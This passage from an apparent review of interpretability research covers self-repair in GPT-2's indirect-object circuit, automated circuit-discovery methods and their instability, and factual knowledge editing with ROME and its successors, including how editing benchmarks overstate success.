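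Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and could therefore encourage redundancy. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that much apparent self-repair occurs because some later components counteract an earlier component's signal even when the model is intact. In their account, removing the signal shrinks or reverses this opposition, so the later components appear to compensate even though the model has not switched to a backup.

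They vary the strength of the signal, λ, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and model a later component's contribution as a straight line:

E = b + g × λ.

If g is negative, the component acts as a counterweight, contributing less as the signal grows. In a made-up example, let b be 0.5 and g be −1. The component contributes −0.5 in the intact model, which works against the right answer, and +0.5 once the signal is gone. Researchers running an ablation study would measure a gain of 1 and might call the component a backup, although its contribution is the same linear function of the signal in both cases.

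In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted this pattern, all as counterweights, and the other three did not. Consistent with the theory, Wang and colleagues found that after they ablated the name movers, one of the two negative name movers changed from opposing the correct name to supporting it. However, four of the eight backup heads already attended to names and copied them much as name movers do, which would not be expected of counterweights. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from a different task, judging whether statements are true, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ahmad and colleagues note that the most systematic earlier study, by Rushing and Nanda, concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Counterweights probably explain part of self-repair, but it is too early to conclude that they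 explain all of it.

### Changed prompts

The three-step rule makes predictions about prompts that repeat both names. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) describes two. The first inserts "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, so each name occurs twice and a rule that discards repeated names has nothing left to output. The second adds "Mary sat on a bench" as well. Mary then occurs three times and John twice, so a rule that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John".

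Wang and colleagues had already tried prompts of the first kind on the full model. Its error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Adding a third mention of John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra sentence did not cause the increase. This is a successful prediction from the circuit, although the team admits that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

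But the model still preferred "Mary" on about 77% of these prompts, which the rule doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern their analysis didn't cover. The circuit can also fail on ordinary prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which it failed systematically on some harmless inputs. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into families. An average over 15 templates may therefore blend several somewhat different circuits.

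### Other tasks and other models

The circuit's components also serve other tasks. Makou and colleagues list a study by Merullo and colleagues, first released in 2023, among those that found components shared between related tasks. This sharing makes it more plausible that the heads do general jobs such as copying or detecting repetition. It also means that an engineer who ablates them to change one behaviour may disturb others.

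Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia models of different sizes, and Makou and colleagues summarise the result as consistent IOI circuits across scales. When the original team looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that affected the output directly, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. The researchers used pairs of prompts that repeat different names and so call for opposite answers. They copied the outputs of a set of heads at the last token from one prompt into the other and checked whether the answer flipped. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set that flipped the answer on more than 90% of pairs had three heads. In each of the five other models, two heads were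 enough. At a 95% threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three. In one model, the number needed rose from two to three and returned to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%.

These numbers cover only the last step of the task, so they don't conflict with the 26 heads of the full circuit. They show that a head count from one model won't necessarily hold for related models. But a different count is weak evidence of a different algorithm. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections were largely interchangeable in a copying task.

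Small samples make such counts even less reliable. He and colleagues tested claims that a set of heads clears a threshold when it actually falls half a percentage point short. When they relied only on the measured result from 100 prompts, they accepted the false claim 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted it 16% of the time.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares models without matching individual heads. It reports a small set of directions in activation space that carries the answer in six models (three sizes of GPT-2 and versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5). Reversing the activations along these directions made all six models prefer the wrong name almost every time. In five of the models, removing the directions at either the subject's second mention or the last token alone did limited damage, but removing them at both brought performance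 close to chance. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads carry information between these two positions. This suggests that newer models hold the answer in similar places, but it does not establish that they use the same classes of heads to compute it.

### Where the finding stands

A retest supported the roles assigned to the main heads. The name movers copy a name to the output, and the S-inhibition heads steer them away from the subject, including when this goes wrong. The general scheme probably transfers to other models, but the number of heads does not. The three-step rule is a good summary of how GPT-2 small gets the original templates right, but it doesn't cover the model's errors or prompts that repeat both names. The circuit's measured completeness depends on the ablation, the prompts and the averaging method, so there is no single figure for it.

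The circuit is now too well known to be a good test of AI research agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main heads, apparently from memory. Engineers can use the method from this work to trace an output back through the model, but a component may matter even if ablating it changes little, and a circuit that reproduces a model's correct answers may not explain its mistakes.

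## Circuits found by automated search

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, working back from one receiver to the next. Automated search does part of that work by finding the connections that matter for a task, but it doesn't determine what they do. Explaining the resulting circuit still largely requires human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026).

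The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

### Scoring every edge

The direct method is to apply activation patching to one edge at a time. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are". During the run, they replace what one node sends to another with what it would have sent on a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". The edge's score is the resulting change in the output. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, repeats this test and deletes every edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. Each test needs its own run of the model, which takes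 a lot of compute in a large model with many edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once. Let L be a loss that rises as the model does worse on the task. For an edge from node u to node v, let z be what u sends on the clean prompt and z′ what it sends on the corrupted one. The estimate is

score = (z′ − z) · g,

where g is the gradient of L at v's input, the rate at which the loss changes as that input changes slightly. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge on a pair of prompts. The original version, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), then sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top k.

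The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from z to z′. Suppose an edge's value is 1 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, and the loss is flat near 1 but rises steeply closer to 4. EAP then gives the edge a score of (4 − 1) × 0 = 0, although patching it would raise the loss considerably.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients to EAP. It blends the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, typically five, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. If the five gradients in the example are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, their average is 0.5 and the score is 1.5. EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as EAP, but far less than patching every edge.

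After choosing the edges, the experimenter discards any that don't lead to the output, lets every edge outside the remaining circuit carry corrupted activations, and measures faithfulness as in the previous section. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1 to 2% of its edges.

### What the estimate gives up

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was largest on harder tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where EAP's top 100 or 200 edges contained no complete path from input to output, so pruning the dead-end edges left an empty circuit. But on IOI, measured by logit difference, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

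EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, but its total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's. EAP-IG's advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges better. The score for an individual edge is therefore not a reliable measurement of that edge's effect.

Exact patching also scores each edge separately, so two redundant edges can both receive low scores and drop out of the circuit. ACDC partly avoids this by testing each edge after removing the edges it has already rejected.

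Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG on a copying task in Pythia models. With the same number of edges, ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy in models of 160 million parameters and above, while EAP-IG's recovered 2 to 15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the full model's accuracy. However, extracting the circuits with ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours in total, for models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

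### What a shared benchmark found

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared search methods on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They used four language models with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters. They also trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified, so they could check search results against a known answer.

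The main score, circuit-model distance, measures faithfulness across all circuit sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the distance is the area between f(k) and 1 as k runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect method scores 0. For the known circuit, the reported score is the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

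| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
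| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | too much memory |

*MIB* ranks EAP-IG with blended inputs first on average, with the other gradient methods and the learned mask close behind. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because the method is slow, so they had to run it on fewer examples, and because scores for individual edges poorly predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

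These results are consistent with EAP-IG's poor performance in the Pythia models. Half of the range of k covers circuits that keep more than half of all edges, which nobody would try to interpret, and only a fiftieth covers circuits with under 2% of the edges. By the same formula, a method whose circuits recover nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% onwards would score about 0.015, better than most entries in the table. The benchmark is a reasonable guide to which method to try first, but an engineer who wants a small circuit needs to check faithfulness at that size.

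Later entries improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition that used the benchmark, reports that combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

The benchmark's second track tests how well methods locate an intermediate value inside a model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a method has located the carry, replacing the activations there with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method learned directions in activation space from examples labelled with the intermediate value. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation vector.

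### How much the circuit changes between runs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the output of EAP-IG depends on choices that should not matter. They ran it on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using IOI, subject-verb agreement and a task that involves completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

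The researchers compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72 ÷ 128, or 0.56. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
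| Resample the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generate a new set in the same way | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Oddly, resampling the prompts changed the circuits more than using an entirely new set did. A resampled set repeats some prompts and omits about a third of the originals, so part of the instability may come from having fewer distinct prompts. The last row is also not quite comparable to the others because it leaves out subject-verb agreement.

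Méloux and colleagues then changed the variant of EAP, the way of combining scores across prompts and the kind of ablation. In the instruction-tuned Llama, they compared the circuits from seven settings with a median circuit for each task. The Jaccard index fell as low as 0.09 for the year task and 0.07 for IOI.

The IOI overlap of 0.07 is less alarming than it looks because the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges. One shared edge between a circuit of nine edges and a circuit of six gives that value. The circuits also disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82% of prompts. The search stopped as soon as the selected edges formed a path from input to output, without requiring the circuit to work. The study therefore shows that EAP-IG can return very different circuits under reasonable settings, but many of those circuits would have failed a faithfulness test. GPT-2 small gave more stable and more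 accurate circuits than either Llama model, which is a reason not to judge a method on GPT-2 alone.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their prompts and report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error. They also recommend reporting and justifying every setting, ideally with a test of how much it matters, and adding noise to the token vectors as a stress test.

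### The same components for different tasks

A stable circuit may still reveal little about its task if the same components would turn up for any other task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard science questions. It used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

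For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the study took the top-scoring 10% of nodes as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit contained every node that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. *Reuse* is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus its average loss from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. The study ran this analysis once with heads and MLP layers as nodes and once with single MLP neurons, scoring nodes with EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP).

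| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were less consistent across prompts, but ablating a task's own circuit did much more harm than ablating another task's, except on indirect object identification (IOI), where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits.

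The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 between EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks, but 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task.

MLP layers explain much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. In the Gemma models, MLP layers made up over 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. Removing that many whole layers would probably damage almost any behaviour, so the small gap is weaker evidence about attention heads. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components in one task's circuit but not another's. For most tasks, this either harmed other tasks just as much or did little harm at all. For addition, it removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This suggests that task-specific components can exist, but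 a search alone does not separate them from the components every task needs.

### Different edges, the same computation

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were. The task was to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C. They used five Pythia models and five sets of tokens, four from different frequency bands and one mixed control. They ran ACDC three times on each combination of model and token set, which gave 75 circuits.

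The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. Rare tokens gave larger circuits in all but the smallest model. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, with a gap in the Jaccard index of 0.01 to 0.03. Results varied far more between repeated searches within one band. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches.

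To test whether the differences mattered, the team took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found only in one band. The added edges improved results on other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own band, which suggests that they do nothing special for rare words. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuit.

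This negative result is more convincing because the same procedure detected a difference where one existed. The team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another, and the circuits it found for the two behaviors differed in both edges and function. But the Pythia circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from common tokens reached only 72% accuracy on rarer tokens, while circuits from rarer tokens reached 92% on common ones. The team attributes this gap to circuit size, and it did not appear on subject-verb agreement.

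### One circuit, several mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that a single search can combine the circuits for two different tasks. They mixed addition prompts with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. But a search on the mixed dataset returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Almost all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore no evidence that the model processes all the prompts in it the same way.

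A circuit found on one variant of a task can also fail on another variant of the same task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as IOI with two people and IOI with three, across four tasks and three models. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the faithfulness of the circuit for naming the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

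The proposed remedy records which edges have high scores on each prompt, clusters the prompts by these patterns and searches each cluster separately. In GPT-2 small, this cleanly separated IOI from sequence copying without task labels. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. Four of those pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different variants, compared with two under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering is useful for suggesting that a dataset contains more than one mechanism, but each suggestion needs its own test.

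### How the three results fit together

All three studies count against treating one search result as *the* circuit for a task. They also indicate that the number of components two circuits share is a poor measure of how similarly they function. Hanna and colleagues had already seen this in GPT-2 small. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category shared 58% of their combined nodes, but when each was tested on the other's task, one had a faithfulness of 0.61 and the other only 0.2.

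The two studies seem to disagree about whether a task has a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues found one computation behind many circuits, while Rai and colleagues found several mechanisms behind one. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Rai and colleagues also tested sequence copying, where all nine pairs transferred in both directions, perhaps because copying is more uniform than finding an object in a list.

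Li and Subramani's overlapping circuits are harder to reconcile with Rai and colleagues' task circuits, which failed on one another's tasks, though the studies' different methods may explain this. Li and Subramani removed components, while Rai and colleagues kept selected edges and corrupted the rest. Two tasks can need the same MLP layers but route information between them differently. Removing components would not reveal the difference in routing. Testing only isolated circuits could fail to show how much damage an edit to a shared layer would do.

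### What to record when running a search

Automated search passes a retest better for what a circuit does than for which edges it contains. It can support the claim that a set of connections is enough for a behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the set is unique, belongs only to that task or runs a particular algorithm. A useful record of a search would include:

- the exact model, the clean and corrupted prompts, how they were sampled and the random seeds
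- the unit of the search (edges, components, neurons or features), the scoring method and its settings, and the rule for choosing the final size
- faithfulness on new prompts at several sizes, next to random circuits of the same size
- the kind of ablation, and whether the test kept only the selected edges or every output of a selected component
- the overlap between circuits from repeated searches, and the edges that most of them share
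- the circuit's performance on variants of the task, and the damage to unrelated tasks when it is ablated.

The fourth item can change the conclusion. When Makou and colleagues kept only the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When they let those components use all their outgoing edges, accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. Repeating the search can also improve the circuit. Keeping the edges found in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

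## Locating a stored fact in order to edit it

Some facts a language model has learned are wrong or out of date, and training a new model to correct them is expensive. An engineer who could find where a model stores a fact might be able to change that part and leave the rest alone. Researchers call this knowledge editing or model editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed causal tracing to locate a fact and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to rewrite it.

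### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing is activation patching with random noise in place of a second prompt. For example, the model should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Adding noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") hides which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls. The experimenter then restores one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise and records how much of the lost probability returns.

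*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.401, the tracing effect for that activation would be 0.4.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Most of this came from the MLP layers, as restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt were also important, but the model is about to produce the answer there anyway.

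The team proposed, based on this result, that middle MLP layers detect the subject and add stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt. The peak used as evidence for this location depends heavily on the use of noise, a weakness described in the first section.

### Rewriting the fact

ROME treats part of an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of the layer's neuron activations. The layer multiplies k by a weight matrix W, and the result, Wk, is the value that it adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME replaces W with

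Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

- k\* is the key for the Space Needle. It is the average of the neuron activations at the subject's last token over several texts with random openings.
- v\* is an output that would make the model answer "Paris". An optimiser searches for it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
- v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the output the engineer wants and the output the layer gives now.
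- C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from directions that many other keys use.
- The divisor scales the change so that Ŵk\* is exactly v\*.

The added matrix has rank one, so it can move the layer's output in only one direction, Λ. How far the output moves depends on how much a key overlaps with k\*. Suppose C has no effect and k\* is (1, 2), whose dot product with itself is 5. The key (2, −1) has a dot product of 0 with k\*, so its value stays the same. The key (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with k\*, so its value receives three fifths of the change meant for the Space Needle. An edit can therefore also change the values of subjects with similar keys.

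The same algebra works for any matrix that maps keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, a non-transformer architecture.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". On 7,500 of these in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one every time, and 96.4% of the time when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it remained more probable 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the edited statements but cut the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. These scores are lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, and the model need not produce it.

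Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Whether tracing finds the right layer

That comparison averaged over many facts. Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if, for any particular fact, editing the layer that tracing identifies works no better than editing another. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time.

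They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They also used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those nine layers and scored the edit as

(probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before).

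If a false answer had a probability of 0.02 before the edit and 0.9 afterwards, the score would be 0.88 ÷ 0.98, or 0.90.

Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Yet edits at layer 6, ROME's default, scored 99% on average. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

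The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This pattern probably also accounts for much of the layer effect. But Hase and colleagues also found no relationship when they used scores for paraphrases or similar subjects, another dataset, GPT-2 XL, or a tracing method that sets activations to zero.

They also tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely, because a fact's location might matter more for erasing it, strengthening it or restoring the answer the model gives under noise than for replacing it. They tested these variants with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It did best in fact forcing, where the edit must make the model give the right answer even though the subject is noisy, as it is in tracing. Even there, ignoring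 the tracing result and always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better.

Tracing can correctly locate information without helping engineers choose a layer to edit. It measures which activations carry the fact during a run, whereas an edit changes weights to produce a different answer. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong change at layer 6 can override what the model adds at layer 18. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, which would make the exact layer unimportant. Tracing did help identify the subject's last token as, on average, a good position to edit.

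A measurement of where a model stores a fact can replicate even if that location is not the best place to edit the fact. Testing whether the location is useful for editing requires edits to both the located part and other parts. If edits work equally well elsewhere, success at the located part is no evidence that locating the fact helped.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 facts to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by training one part of the model at a time, with 160 trials in Llama alone. Almost any part of any layer could learn nearly all of the facts. The location affected how well the edits carried over to paraphrases and how much the model's other abilities suffered, but the team found good locations by trying them all. Some users of ROME now skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026),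 a test of editing moral judgements, uses the default layer in a popular editing toolkit.

### Scores under teacher forcing and in free generation

Most editing research has scored edits with teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the question together with the correct answer and checks the model's prediction at each position. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Horacio Coppola". If the model predicts "Walter" first, the evaluator marks that position wrong but still supplies "Horacio" before the next prediction, so the model can get credit for "Coppola". In free generation, the model would have to continue from "Walter". The usual test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer.

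Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, replaced this procedure with an ordinary question-answering test. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets, and applied six editing methods to questions that a model had answered wrongly. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate after a single edit was 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% under the usual procedure. Fine-tuning succeeded on 61.1% of questions and ROME on 58.5%, but GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, on only 1.2%.

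The team then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | Fine-tuning (FT-M) | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test: question alone, teacher forcing | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add instructions to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Let the model generate freely | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
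| Have another model judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the answer run until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Teacher forcing inflated ROME's score by about 8 points, and cutting off the answer inflated it by almost 23. Without the cut-off, edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Such a model has learned the fact in some sense, so the last row understates how often the edit worked, though it is still the closest to what a user would see.

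### Related facts

Edited models often fail to infer what follows from a new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in France after an edit places it in Paris. Meng and colleagues noted that ROME edits a fact in one direction only, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports that editing methods do significantly worse on facts that follow from an edited fact than on the edited fact itself.

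Ren, Song and colleagues measured this in freely generated text, using a larger model as judge (*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, 2026). They applied a whole dataset of edits one after another to a version of Llama 8B trained for reasoning. They compared methods including AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME that limits each update to directions meant to leave other stored facts unchanged, and SCR, which keeps new facts as text outside the model and adds relevant ones to the prompt.

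| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Related facts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

AlphaEdit taught the model nearly half of the facts but barely improved its answers to related questions. After editing, the model scored 8.0 on unrelated facts, about half the unedited model's 15.5, which is a serious loss. On the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit reached 69.5 on the edited facts but only 8.6 on related ones. Retrieval did much better on related facts but still missed more than half.

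Ren and colleagues found cases where an edited reasoning model produced the right next word, but then reasoned from the old fact and undid the correction. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, question more generally whether a correct answer to a particular prompt is good evidence that the model's stored knowledge has changed.

### Many edits in succession

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study how models store facts, one edit at a time, not for large-scale use. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* applied 1,000 edits in succession, ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% in all three models tested. Even under teacher forcing, it was only 3 to 11%. The six methods averaged about 9%. Fine-tuning had the highest success rate, 40.5%, but it badly damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions.

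Ren and colleagues found that ROME edits also harmed the reasoning model's performance on mathematics and other tasks. Accuracy dropped by 2.7 points on average after ten edits and to nearly zero after 100. As a hypothesis still to be tested, they propose that a model's activations vary very little along some directions, so a small edit can be large relative to the normal signal there, and that repeated edits make this worse. In their data, greater distortion went with worse performance for ROME and MEMIT, but the relationship was not significant for AlphaEdit. The link may also arise only because distortion and failure both grow with the number of edits.

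### Better methods for batches

Several methods since ROME handle many edits better. MEMIT, from Meng's group, inserts many facts in one calculation and spreads the change over several layers. On QAEdit, it did best when given all 1,000 edits in one batch, though its success rate was below 30%. AlphaEdit keeps working over long sequences of edits, as the table shows, and it left the reasoning model's accuracy almost unchanged after 100 edits.

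*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, which shares several authors with *The Mirage of Model Editing*, argues that researchers had dismissed fine-tuning because they used it badly. They trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. The standard approach goes through the entire set several times. With 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B, switching to the standard approach alone raised FT-M's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7%, and from 67.2% to 91.8% on paraphrases. The model's score on general abilities rose from 28 to 39, still well below the 57 it scored with a method that learned almost none of the facts and so barely changed the model. Updating on several facts at once reduced the damage further.

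With these changes and a well-chosen layer, the team reports scaling to 100,000 edits and to models of up to 72 billion parameters without loss of general abilities. This partly differs from editing in succession, because the engineer has to keep all earlier edits and retrain on them when new ones arrive. However, edits rarely arrive strictly one by one, and the team points out that this training takes little compute.

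Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim an even larger scale in *UltraEdit*, with up to 2 million edits and high accuracy on questions built from the Wikidata database. They also report running more than seven times as fast as the previous best method. Their method calculates each update in one step from the model's activations and gradients, which it rescales using running averages to keep later edits stable. Gu and Huang also led *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, and the doubts that paper raises about benchmark scores apply to this result as well.

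### Choosing between an edit, retrieval and fine-tuning

Retrieval is the better default for facts that change often or affect other facts. SCR beat every weight-editing method that Ren and colleagues tested, and an engineer can correct or delete a stored text without changing the model. But responses are slower, because the system has to search its store and the model has to read a longer prompt.

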